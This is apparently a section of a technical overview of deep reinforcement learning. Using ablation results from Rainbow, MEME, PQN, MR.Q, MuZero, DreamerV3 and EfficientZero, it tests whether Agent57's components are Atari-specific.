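Agent57's critics think its designers added parts to handle particular Atari games. If so, removing a part should lower scores mainly on the games it was added for, and the parts should help little on other tasks. Researchers have tested versions of both predictions, though mostly on related agents.

### Rainbow: six parts of unequal value

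Three years before Agent57, *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six published improvements to DQN in one agent, then removed them one at a time. With all six, the agent reached a median score of 223%, compared with 79% for DQN. It matched DQN's final performance after only 7 million frames.

| Part | What it does | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Replays badly predicted experience more often | Large drop in the median |
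| Multi-step learning | Uses several real rewards before relying on a prediction | Large drop in the median |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the spread of possible returns as well as their average | No difference for 40 million frames, then the agent fell behind |
| Noisy Nets | Explores by adding learned noise to the network | Worse overall, with large drops on several games and small gains on others |
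| Dueling network | Estimates how good a situation is separately from how good each action is | No significant difference overall |
| Double Q-learning | Picks the next action with one network and values it with another | Little difference overall |

The critics' complaint doesn't fit the two most important parts, prioritised replay and multi-step learning. The full agent beat the versions missing either one on 53 of the 57 games, so these parts helped on far more than a few difficult games. The last three parts in the table helped on some games and hurt on others.

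Multi-step learning helps so widely because of the way rewards spread through DQN's predictions. DQN trains each prediction toward one real reward plus its own prediction for the next screen. Rainbow waits for three real rewards:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+3}, a')$$

A single update can therefore use a new reward to change the value of a situation three steps earlier, whereas DQN passes the reward back one step at a time. The researchers tried one, three and five steps and chose three.

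Double Q-learning shows how one part can make another redundant. It corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values, which arises because DQN always trains toward the highest predicted value. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, and the network is equally likely to predict 0.5 or 1.5 for each, independently. The higher prediction is 1.5 three times out of four, so it averages 1.25. If one network picks the action and another network with independent errors values it, the average is 1.

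Rainbow hardly needed double Q-learning, which corrects overestimated values. Its distributional part could only represent values between −10 and 10, and the actual returns were often above 10, so its predictions were too low. Hessel and colleagues suspect that this limit cancelled out the overestimation, and that double Q-learning would matter more with a wider range.

An ablation measures only what a part adds when the other five are present. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may do little harm, making both look useless. Hessel and colleagues also left most combinations of the six parts untried. They conclude that all but one brought clear benefits, which seems generous to the dueling network and double Q-learning. Whether a part is needed may also depend on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a 2021 paper by Obando-Ceron and Castro,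 who argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions between Rainbow's components.

### MEME: the same 57 wins from far less play

Kapturowski and colleagues looked for what was slowing Agent57 down. Their redesigned agent, MEME, passed the human baseline on every game within 390 million frames (about 75 days of continuous play), while Agent57 needed 78 billion.

Agent57 takes its training targets from an older copy of its network, as the 2015 DQN did. This is stable but slow, because a discovery can't affect the targets until the program next updates the copy. MEME takes its targets from the newest network and uses the older copy as a check. It ignores an example if the newest prediction is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away.

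Suppose the older copy estimates an action's value at 10, the newest network estimates it at 13, and MEME permits a gap of 2. MEME skips the update if the target is 15, because that would widen the gap, but makes it if the target is 9, because that would move the newest estimate back toward the older one.

MEME also learns more from each stretch of play. It uses the data to train its whole family of policies, while Agent57 trains only the policy that produced the data. Stored actions often differ from those the agent would choose now, and when they do, Agent57 tends to give little weight to the rewards that followed. MEME still counts those rewards if its network's value estimate for the stored action is within about 1% of its estimate for the preferred one.

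Some of the remaining changes are meant to improve stability. The policies' values can differ greatly in scale, so MEME divides each policy's prediction errors by their usual size. An extra output learns a smoothed version of the agent's choices, which otherwise change often as the values shift. MEME also uses a deeper image network.

MEME adds four mechanisms to Agent57: the check against the older copy, the training of every policy, the scaling of errors and the smoothed policy. It replaces Agent57's image network and rule for stored actions, merges most of the two value networks into one, and cuts the family of policies from 32 to 16. It keeps the recurrent memory, prioritised replay, episodic memory, RND and the meta-controller. By most counts, MEME therefore has more parts than Agent57, as the critics would expect.

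The merged value networks are harder for the critics to explain. Agent57 did clearly worse without its second network. In MEME, the values for score and novelty share everything except their final layers. Kapturowski and colleagues went further and trained a single output to predict the total, with similar results. With their more stable learner, the second network that Agent57 needed was no longer important.

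None of the new mechanisms is specific to one game. But Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris and Surround, so they too worked from the known failures. They ran their ablations on the same eight games, and every change helped. Performance fell most when the agent took its targets from the older copy without the check. Scaling the errors made less difference, perhaps because other changes have some of the same effect.

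| | MEME | MuZero | MEME | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 200 million | 200 million | 1 billion | 90 billion |
| Games above human | 54 | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| Mean | 3,305% | 2,856% | 4,087% | 4,766% |
| Median | 848% | 1,006% | 1,185% | 1,933% |
| 25th percentile | 282% | 153% | 478% | 387% |
| 5th percentile | 100% | 28% | 119% | 116% |

Agent57 still has higher mean and median scores, though it played 90 times as much. The 200-fold reduction is based on the number of frames each agent needed to finish its slowest game. Reductions on individual games ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing, with a median of 35-fold.

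Agent57 beat the human baseline by its narrowest margin on Skiing. MEME beat it comfortably there, averaging −3,273 against the human's −4,337, even though its longest horizon is only a third of Agent57's. MEME also passed the human baseline on all 57 games, within 505 million frames, when the console sometimes ignored the agent's choice and repeated its previous action. Agent57 was never tested under that condition. MEME's weakest result was on Pitfall!, where it averaged 7,821 after a billion frames, above the human's 6,464, but with a spread of 16,816.

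### PQN: doing without replay

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) tried to simplify DQN itself. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, they removed the replay buffer and the older copy of the network, the two parts that had kept DQN stable, and called the result PQN, for parallelised Q-network.

DQN needs stabilising because it learns from targets that include its own predictions, so an overestimate in one prediction can raise the target for another, and the errors can compound. PQN controls this mainly with *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the average of each layer's values and divides by their spread so that no screen can produce extremely large numbers inside the network.

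Gallici and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this normalisation and a small penalty on large weights make learning converge if the network is wide enough. They tested the idea on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make such methods diverge, and the normalised version converged. In their other experiments they didn't need the penalty. They also point out that learning can converge to wrong predictions.

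PQN plays many copies of a game at once and trains on the fresh experience, then discards it. It also has its own form of multi-step learning, which blends real rewards with predictions at every step:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much weight the target gives to what happened later rather than to the network's prediction. Suppose there is no reward now, the network predicts that the next screen is worth 2, and the rewards that follow that screen suggest it is worth 4. Ignoring the discount factor, a $\lambda$ of 0.65 gives a target of $0.65 \times 4 + 0.35 \times 2 = 3.3$. DQN's target would be 2. In tests on ten Atari games, a $\lambda$ of 0.65 worked best, and a $\lambda$ of 0, which is DQN's method, did much worse.

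On those ten games, PQN scored higher than PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy more directly, and trained in one hour instead of two and a half. On the full set, PQN needed an extra 100 million frames to match Rainbow's median score. Those frames took about 30 minutes, whereas Rainbow takes around three days to train on each game. PQN also did slightly better than PPO on Craftax, a large exploration and survival game, with 16% of the maximum score against 15.3%, and did well on several games for teams of agents.

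So an agent can match Rainbow's typical score without several of Rainbow's parts, but it can't yet reach the human level on as many games as MEME. In runs of up to 400 million frames, PQN reached that level on 40 of the 57 games, while MEME had passed it on all 57 by 390 million. PQN fell short mainly on the hard exploration games, which Gallici and colleagues attribute to its epsilon-greedy exploration, a method they call too simple for the benchmark. The two agents differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole 17-game gap to novelty rewards. But the gap is mainly in hard exploration games, where we would expect it if agents need those rewards or a substitute for them.

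The replay buffer is a clearer case of a part whose usefulness depends on the training setup. DQN's designers found that it did far worse without one. When Gallici and colleagues gave PQN a buffer of a million experiences, it reached the same final score but took about six times as long to train. PQN runs many games at once, so its fresh experience is already varied and a buffer adds little.

A simulator can easily supply varied experience that is hard to get in the real world. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, Carmack calls training on many parallel copies of an environment easier than learning from a single stream. PQN can run on a single copy, but it clearly benefits from more. It has also become a base for new designs, such as the different image network proposed in *Hadamax Encoding* (2025).

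### Replacing the rules of thumb that suit Atari

Rainbow kept several of DQN's habits so that the comparison with older agents would be fair, and its designers suggested that later agents might do without them. Hessel and three other members of that team then tested the suggestion. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced four fixed rules with components that adapt to the task. (An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learner.)

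On all 57 Atari games, the experiments compared a fully adaptive actor-critic agent with versions that each had one of the old rules put back.

| Fixed rule | Adaptive replacement | Which did better on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Cut every reward to between −1 and 1 | Rescale values according to the returns seen so far | The fixed rule, by a significant margin |
| Use one tuned discount factor | Learn the discount factor during training | The replacement, slightly |
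| Repeat every action four times | Choose how long to repeat each action, up to six times | The fixed rule, slightly |
| Shrink the screen, remove its colour and stack four frames | Give the full-colour screen to a recurrent network | The replacement |

Rescaling alone would alter every prediction the network has learned, so the method they used, PopArt, also adjusts the network's last layer to compensate. Suppose an output of 3 on a scale of 10 stands for a value of 30. If the scale grows to 20, PopArt changes the last layer so that the output becomes 1.5, and the value is still 30.

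The agent learns the discount factor by calculating how a small change in it would have altered the latest update, and whether that would have helped on the next batch of experience. It measures this by undiscounted rewards. The learned horizon rose to about 1,000 steps in games such as Robotank and Bank Heist, and fell in Surround and Double Dunk. Agent57's controller also adapts the horizon to the game, but it can only choose from a list that people wrote.

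Clipping rewards was the only old rule with a large advantage, though PopArt did much better on several games. In Centipede, for example, the agent with clipped rewards got stuck on a poor strategy. Hessel and colleagues suggest that seeking frequent rewards, whatever their size, happens to be a good strategy in many Atari games. If so, clipping, which researchers introduced to keep training stable, also built useful knowledge about Atari into the agent.

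They then moved two agents to 28 simulated control problems in the DeepMind Control Suite, where an agent sets continuous forces instead of pressing buttons. One agent had all the adaptive components and the other had all the fixed rules. They didn't retune either agent. They only removed the image-processing layers, since these tasks supply numbers instead of pictures, and changed the outputs to suit continuous actions.

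The adaptive agent did much better on average and was rarely worse. The researchers set both agents up on Atari before trying them on the new tasks, so this comparison is a better test of whether an agent carries over beyond Atari than any score on the 57 games. The adaptive agent also beat, on average, an older agent that other researchers had tuned for this benchmark.

The experiment changed all the rules together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the harm. Reward clipping probably didn't, since rewards in these tasks are already between 0 and 1. The fixed action repeats and discount factor are more likely causes.

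This partly supports the critics, because choices that researchers had made for Atari carried over badly. But the solution was to add parts to the agent. A procedure for learning the discount factor is more complex than a single fixed number, so in this case the agent with more parts was also the more general one. Agent57's controller is the same kind of addition.

### Go-Explore: a shortcut that depends on the picture

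Go-Explore's method of shrinking the screen is a more obvious kind of domain knowledge. Shrinking removes small differences between screens, which lets the agent treat similar ones as the same place. This suits games that show a whole room from a fixed viewpoint. In a first-person game, turning around would change the entire picture even though the player hadn't moved.

Agent57 and MEME also have to judge whether two screens are alike, but they learn how to describe a screen. Kapturowski and colleagues report results for both MEME and Go-Explore on 11 games with randomly repeated actions. MEME scored higher on six of them after a billion frames, compared with at least 10 billion for Go-Explore. But on Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore scored 43,791 and MEME scored 9,429. The agents differ in other ways too, but the learned method is clearly not better on every game.

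MEME also has a built-in assumption that the console carries out the action the agent chooses. Like NGU, it learns its descriptions by predicting the agent's actions, so when the console ignores the agent's choice, the recorded action is wrong. Kapturowski and colleagues think this is why MEME's average scores fell slightly under those conditions.

### MR.Q: one set of settings for 118 environments

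Researchers usually build an algorithm around one benchmark. Rainbow is a standard choice for Atari, and TD3 is one for simulated robots. Both use a discount factor of 0.99 and store a million experiences, but most of their other settings differ. For example, TD3's learning rate is 16 times as high as Rainbow's, and Rainbow starts with 20,000 random steps, compared with 1,000 for TD3.

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) presents MR.Q, a single model-free algorithm designed to handle both kinds of task. MR.Q encodes each observation as a vector, then combines that vector with an action to form a second one. It learns both encodings by predicting the reward, the next observation's vector and whether the episode will end. Separate networks learn the values and the policy from these vectors alone, so they never process pixels or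 joint angles directly.

This is how a model-based agent learns its model, but MR.Q never plans with the model. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the main benefit of learning a model is the description of the world learned along with it. They prove that in a simplified, linear setting, learning values directly gives the same answer as calculating them from a learned model. They also show that the error in the values is at most the model's error, suitably weighted, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, a model error of 0.01 could produce a value error of up to 1. The practical version of MR.Q drops the linear assumption, so the theory motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

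Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q with the same hyperparameters on four benchmarks containing 118 environments in total. The environments cover both image and numerical inputs, and both discrete and continuous actions. MR.Q's average scores were competitive with those of other general agents and the best specialised ones. It was also smaller and much faster than general agents that use a world model, such as DreamerV3.

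Calling MR.Q "competitive" doesn't mean that it beat the specialists on their own benchmarks. It also uses a different first network for images. More importantly, its designers chose design features that perform well across benchmarks, so testing it on four familiar benchmarks is less strict than the 2019 test, though wider. The result is evidence that one algorithm can handle many known kinds of task, a broader version of what Agent57 did for 57 games.

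Later researchers have reused MR.Q's design without much retuning. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the original hyperparameters in all its experiments. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds planning to MR.Q, uses one set of settings for every benchmark, and takes all but one of the planning settings from an existing agent.

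### What Atari can still test

Carmack thinks the old games still pose unsolved problems if researchers change how agents play them. Standard Atari software waits for the agent to choose an action and then carries it out at once. His team built a physical version in which a camera films the screen, motors move a joystick, and a laptop runs the agent in real time.

The machinery adds a delay between seeing and acting. According to the *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, most classic model-free agents get worse gradually as the delay grows, but many modern high-scoring ones fail because their predictions are based on actions taking effect immediately. A programmer could recover much of the lost performance by writing a matching delay into the agent. Carmack objects that this would avoid the problem, and Agent57's critics dislike this kind of fix.

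To his surprise, the hardest part of the project was reading the score reliably. An agent playing in an emulator receives its reward directly, so it never has to read the score. The team dropped some games because the score wasn't always visible.

Carmack also wants agents to learn games one after another. MEME, like Agent57, trains from scratch on each game. When an agent that learns continuously returns to an old game after practising others, it plays almost randomly at first, although it relearns the game faster than it did the first time. He proposes a benchmark that cycles through a set of games and counts only the scores from the last cycle. To do well, an agent would have to remember old games and use them to learn new ones.

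He also suggests giving the agent its total reward only when it loses a life or the game ends, which turns any game into a hard exploration game. This would be a good test of Agent57's exploration parts, because researchers could try novelty rewards on dozens of games that had no influence on the design of those rewards.

Carmack's view of BBF, an agent that learns Atari games from relatively little play, gives the critics some support. Resetting BBF's network during training dramatically improves its performance, and he takes this as a clear sign that something more fundamental is wrong with how these networks learn. A part like this can raise scores without fixing the underlying fault.

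### Which of Agent57's parts survive

MEME builds directly on Agent57. PQN and MR.Q come from other lines of deep reinforcement learning research, so a part that also appears in them is likely to be useful beyond Atari's hardest games.

| Part of Agent57 | MEME (2022) | PQN (2024) | MR.Q (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step learning | Yes, with a more tolerant rule | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritised replay | Yes | No | Yes |
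| Older copy of the network | Yes, but only as a check | No | Yes |
| Recurrent memory | Yes | Optional | No |
| Novelty rewards | Yes | No | No |
| Family of policies with a controller | Yes, with 16 policies | No | No |
| Separate value networks | Mostly merged | No | No |

All of these agents use multi-step learning, and all but PQN, which stores almost nothing to replay, use prioritised replay. These were also the two most important parts of Rainbow. The critics' account doesn't hold for these two parts, because they deal with problems that any agent of this kind has, such as passing rewards back to earlier actions, and they have lasted across different agents and benchmarks.

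The argument is stronger for the parts that set Agent57 apart. Novelty rewards, the family of policies and the controller reappear only in MEME, which was also built to win all 57 games. Their absence from PQN and MR.Q doesn't prove that they are useless elsewhere, because those agents were built for other purposes, and PQN did poorly on the games that novelty rewards were meant for.

The critics also predicted that the best agents would contain more handmade parts over time. MEME fits that prediction, although its designers found that one of Agent57's parts was no longer necessary. PQN goes against it for typical scores, since it matched Rainbow's median with a much simpler design. None of these results shows a simpler agent catching up on the hardest games.

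Their prediction about unfamiliar tasks remains open. The 2019 experiment tested general settings, such as action repeats, but not novelty rewards or a controller. Running Agent57 and R2D2 unchanged on new tasks with rare rewards would directly test whether Agent57's extra parts still help. Kapturowski and colleagues leave even 3D navigation to future research.

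## Whether world models and planning are modules or general learning

MR.Q trains its networks by predicting what will happen next, but never plans with those predictions. MuZero uses a learned world model to improve how it acts, as does Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and others at Google DeepMind. The world model looks like a module, and is one of the six in LeCun's blueprint. But the agents learn its contents from experience, so people also cite them as examples of general learning. Which description fits better depends partly on how much the model and the planning add to the scores, and partly on whether an agent can learn to plan without a built-in planner.

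### How MuZero plans

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with three connected networks. The *representation network* turns recent observations into a set of numbers called a hidden state. On Atari, it receives the last 32 screens and actions. The *dynamics network* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction network* takes a hidden state and produces a policy, which rates the possible actions, and a value, which estimates the reward still to come.

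MuZero can try out a series of actions in its learned model without playing them in the game. Its hidden states don't need to describe the screen, because the model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies. If clouds drift across the background without affecting the score, the model can ignore them. One of MuZero's main lessons, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is that a model can be useful for planning without predicting pixels.

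Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the present hidden state and follows the most promising actions until it reaches a situation the search hasn't yet examined. There the networks predict the reward, the value and the policy, and the search uses the results to update its estimates for every action along the path. To decide which action to follow, the search gives each one a priority of roughly

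$$Q(a) + 1.25\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the action's average result so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $P(a)$ is the probability the policy gives it. $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action, and $N$ is the total for all actions. Suppose the search has tried "left" 20 times with an average result of 0.7, and "right" 5 times with an average of 0.5. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their priorities are about 0.88 and 0.92. The search tries "right" next, even though its average is lower, because "right" has been tried fewer times.

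MuZero runs 50 simulations per move on Atari and 800 in board games, then picks an action according to how often the search tried each one. If the policy network gives "left" a probability of 60% but the search tries it in 40 of 50 simulations, training moves the network's probability toward 80%. The improved policy makes the next search more effective, so that search produces a better training target.

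For training, the program takes a stretch of stored play and feeds the actions that the agent really took into the model. It compares the model's predictions with what happened, at the starting point and for five steps after it:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(\text{reward error}_k + \text{value error}_k + \text{policy error}_k\right)$$

All three networks learn together from one loss, which includes a small penalty on large weights. The reward target is the real reward, and the policy target comes from the search. On Atari, the value target is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards and the search's estimate of what follows.

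### What MuZero's designers still supplied

AlphaZero's search used the rules of a game to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero learns substitutes for all three. The environment supplies the legal moves for the current position, but not for the later positions in the search. The network soon learns to give illegal moves little probability, because they never occur in its training games. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

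| Part | What MuZero learns | What the designers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation network | Which features of recent play matter | Network design, length of the history |
| Dynamics network | How an action changes the hidden state, and the reward it brings | The assumption that each action has only one outcome |
| Prediction network | The policy and the value | That it should predict these two things |
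| Tree search | The estimates that guide it | The whole procedure, the priority formula, the number of simulations |
| Training | Better targets as the networks improve | The loss, five predicted steps, ten-step returns |

MuZero is not quite a general algorithm across all its games. The number of simulations and the discount factor differ between board games and Atari, and MuZero uses prioritised replay only on Atari. Its inputs also reflect a little knowledge of chess. AlphaZero's input included the last eight positions, but Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly.

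### DreamerV3: practising inside the model

DreamerV3 instead trains its policy on experience generated by its model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, call this learning from imagined trajectories. The agent then acts directly from its policy and never searches before a move.

The world model compresses each observation into a compact code and uses a recurrent network to keep track of what has happened. From this history and the latest action, it learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also has to reconstruct the observation from the code, so unlike MuZero's hidden state, the code must retain much of what is on the screen, whether or not it affects the reward.

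To practise, the program starts from a moment in the agent's stored experience. The policy network picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and they repeat this for about 15 steps. A value network estimates the rewards beyond that point. The program then makes the policy network more likely to pick actions that led to better results. Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing the real game and storing new experience, which the world model trains on.

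Most of the new techniques in DreamerV3 deal with differences in scale. One task may pay 0.01 for a success and another 10,000, so a setting that suits one can ruin learning in the other. DQN avoids this by clipping rewards, whereas DreamerV3 compresses large inputs with a function called symlog:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

This turns 1 into 0.7, 300 into 5.7 and a million into 13.8. The order survives, and very small numbers hardly change.

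The networks predict rewards and values by spreading probability over a fixed list of numbers, with gaps that widen as the numbers grow. The prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If 10 and 20 were neighbors on the list, the right answer for a reward of 13 would be 70% on 10 and 30% on 20. The training error depends on the probabilities and not on the size of the reward, so a huge reward doesn't cause a huge change in the network.

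Exploration has a similar problem. DreamerV3 earns a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, and the right size for the bonus depends on the size of the rewards. The program therefore divides each action's advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected, by

$$\max(1, S)$$

where $S$ is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. If returns spread over 1,000 points, an advantage of 200 becomes 0.2. If they spread over only 0.1, an advantage of 0.02 stays at 0.02. Without the lower limit of 1, it would also become 0.2, and in a task where the agent has found almost no reward, the program would magnify noise and discourage exploration.

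DreamerV3 also uses a single setting for how much to simplify images, while earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different one for each kind of image. A 3D scene is full of detail that doesn't matter, so the model should simplify it, but in some Atari games a few pixels decide the score. DreamerV3 handles both by pushing its image codes only weakly toward being predictable, and stopping once the prediction is good enough.

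### One configuration, more than 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on eight groups of tasks, including Atari, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft. They report that a single configuration outperformed specialised methods. On 30 tasks in 3D environments, for example, DreamerV3 beat two agents that had trained on ten times as much experience. It also beat PPO, the widely used general algorithm, in every group.

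The preprint version, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reports some exceptions. On one group of 16 games with randomised levels, DreamerV3 only matched the best specialist, and the researchers ran it once on each game. They also made some choices by hand despite the "single configuration". They used a smaller network for simulated robots to save time, and decided for each group of tasks how many times the agent should train on each piece of experience. That number ranged from 32 to 1,024, depending on how much play the benchmark allowed. Still, this is far less adjustment than researchers usually make between different kinds of task.

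When Hafner and colleagues removed the new techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, average performance fell in every case. Each technique was critical on some tasks and often made no difference on others. Agent57's critics could make the same criticism here, since these techniques are also handmade parts that fix particular failures. But the failures come from differences between whole families of tasks, and the techniques replace adjustments that people would otherwise make by hand for each family.

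DreamerV3's Atari results show the limits of this generality. On the five games that R2D2 had failed to win, the preprint gives these scores, shown here beside Agent57's:

| Game | Random | Human | DreamerV3 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 1,852 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 26,432 | 79,716 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,965 | −4,203 |
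| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 5,851 | 44,200 |

DreamerV3 scored lower than the human on all five games, and did worse than random play on Skiing. The comparison with Agent57 is unfair to DreamerV3 because Agent57 trained for up to 450 times as long. But lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, because MEME beat the human on 54 of the 57 games with the same 200 million frames as DreamerV3. DreamerV3 works on many more kinds of task than Agent57 has been shown to, but it has no novelty reward, and its world model didn't make up for that on these games.

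### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is the closest thing to a test on a task the designers hadn't tuned for. Hafner and colleagues used their default settings because training took so long that extensive tuning would have been difficult. To get a diamond, a player has to collect or make a series of 12 items, starting with a log and including three kinds of pickaxe, in a world that is different every time. No team in the 2019 MineRL contest had got a diamond, though they worked under much tighter limits.

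All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond in Minecraft during training, without any human recordings. None of the comparison agents, which were trained with PPO, Rainbow or a third model-free algorithm, found any. DreamerV3 averaged about 9 of the 12 possible points per episode, and the best of the others averaged about 7. An earlier system had learned to get diamonds by training on human play and then using reinforcement learning, but it needed 720 graphics processors for nine days, while DreamerV3 used one for the same length of time.

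By the end of training, however, it got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Scientific American (2025) reports that expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to find one.

People also made the task easier. The agent earned a point for each of the 12 items, so it was rewarded along the way to the diamond. It got a list of what it was carrying as well as an image, and could craft an item with a single action. The researchers made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random has trouble holding down a key. None of this changed the learning algorithm, but it helps explain how an agent could succeed here and score nothing on Pitfall!, where the first reward is 14 rooms away.

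The next version, Dreamer 4 (2025), doesn't practise in the game at all. It learns a world model from recordings made in advance and practises inside that model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents it as the first agent to obtain Minecraft diamonds purely from such offline data. The world model gets most of its knowledge from video that doesn't show which buttons the player pressed, and needs only a small amount of data that does. Learning without practising in the real environment would be valuable for robots, whose mistakes can be expensive. The achievement is different from DreamerV3's, because DreamerV3 had to discover everything by playing, while recordings gave Dreamer 4 experience it would otherwise have had to find for itself.

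### Can replay do the work of a model?

DreamerV3 differs from its rivals in many ways, so we can't tell from its scores how much its world model contributes. Researchers had been arguing about this since 2019, when the agent SimPLe learned Atari games by predicting the next video frames and training a model-free algorithm on those predictions. SimPLe played only 400,000 frames of each game, about two hours, while Rainbow normally uses 200 million.

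In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) tested the obvious explanation, that the model let SimPLe learn more from each frame. They gave Rainbow, which has no such model, the same amount of play. Once they had tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, it did better than SimPLe.

A replay buffer can do much of what a learned model does. Both let an agent train many times on the same experience. If the agent pressed "left" on a certain screen, the buffer stores what actually happened, while a model's prediction may be wrong. A model is more useful for actions the agent has never tried, such as pressing "right" on that screen, because it can predict their results. SimPLe gained little from this ability, whereas MuZero's search depends on it.

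The size of the defeat depends on the measure. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the results as comparable and lists scores for SimPLe and for a similar retuned Rainbow by another researcher. This Rainbow has a higher median than SimPLe (20% against 14%) but a lower mean (26% against 44%). Either way, much of the model's apparent advantage came from comparing it with an agent that nobody had tuned for the task.

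### EfficientZero: human-level averages after two hours

Ye and colleagues then made a much stronger case for world models with EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with three additions. After two hours of play per game, it reached a mean human-normalized score of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% on the benchmark's 26 Atari games. (The paper's text also gives slightly different figures, 190.4% and 116.0%.) The human baseline comes from people who had also practised each game for about two hours. DQN had needed 500 times as much play for a similar result.

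EfficientZero scored above the human baseline on 14 of the 26 games. Breakout and Demon Attack account for about 82 of the 194 percentage points in its mean human-normalized score. On Frostbite, the game Lake and colleagues used to show how slowly DQN learns, EfficientZero reached about 5% of the human level, and on Private Eye it scored almost nothing. The 26 games don't include Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing or Solaris.

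EfficientZero's most important addition to MuZero is an extra training signal for the model. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and policies, which provide little information when the agent has barely played. EfficientZero also trains the model to predict a hidden state close to the one that the representation network produces from the real next screen. A hidden state contains at least several hundred numbers, so the model learns far more from each frame than it would from a single reward.

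EfficientZero also changes how the model predicts rewards. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, the player will clearly lose a point, but the exact frame is hard to predict. MuZero has to predict the reward for each step, while EfficientZero predicts the total over several steps.

EfficientZero's last addition changes how it estimates value from old experience. The rewards in a stored stretch of play came from an earlier, weaker policy, so they are a poor measure of the current policy's value. EfficientZero uses fewer real rewards from older experience and estimates the rest by running a new search with its latest networks.

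Ye and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The last two rows of the table show SPR and MuZero, which have none of them. SPR is a version of Rainbow that also learns to predict its own future hidden states, and it had the best earlier results.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the correction for old experience | 147% | 84% |
| Without the prediction of total reward | 148% | 55% |
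| Without the comparison of hidden states | 88% | 34% |
| SPR | 70% | 42% |
| MuZero | 56% | 23% |

Without the comparison of hidden states, EfficientZero's median score falls below that of SPR, which doesn't plan. So besides a model and a search, the agent needed a good way to train the model on little data. The researchers trained another network to turn predicted hidden states back into pictures, to see what the comparison had changed. That network could recover the basic scene only when EfficientZero had trained with the comparison.

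These parts matter less when experience is plentiful. Ye and colleagues found that correcting for old experience became unnecessary and that predicting total reward helped mainly early in training, but comparing hidden states still made learning much faster.

### Breakthrough or combination?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI risk researchers, discussed EfficientZero in a written debate in November 2021. Christiano expected fairly steady progress in areas where many people are working. Yudkowsky thought that large jumps could come from research that few people were pursuing, and suggested EfficientZero as an example. He objected to measuring the jump by scores, and asked how many frames the previous best agent would need to catch up.

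Nobody in the debate had measured that. One estimate was that the most data-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much data, and Christiano suspected the true figure was higher. He still didn't find the result very surprising, because few people had worked on the benchmark and MuZero's designers hadn't aimed at it. He also guessed that earlier agents had improved by factors of two to four in a year. He described the paper as a "giant grab bag" and thought that just combining SPR's predictions with MuZero's search would already have set a clear record.

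The ablations fit his account of where the gain came from, because the most important component closely resembles its counterpart in SPR. But the combination scored far higher than either earlier agent, so agents can improve sharply when someone combines existing parts well. Clune suggested this when he warned that the value of one building block depends on the others. The result doesn't settle the wider disagreement about the pace of AI progress, since both men's views allow for a jump in a small field.

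### What the search adds

EfficientZero's results don't separate the contribution of search from that of the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already tried to separate the two with MuZero. In Go, the trained agent kept getting stronger as they increased its search time to about 100 times what it had during training. On Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit stopped at around 100 simulations per move. MuZero played well even with one simulation, which means picking moves straight from the policy network.

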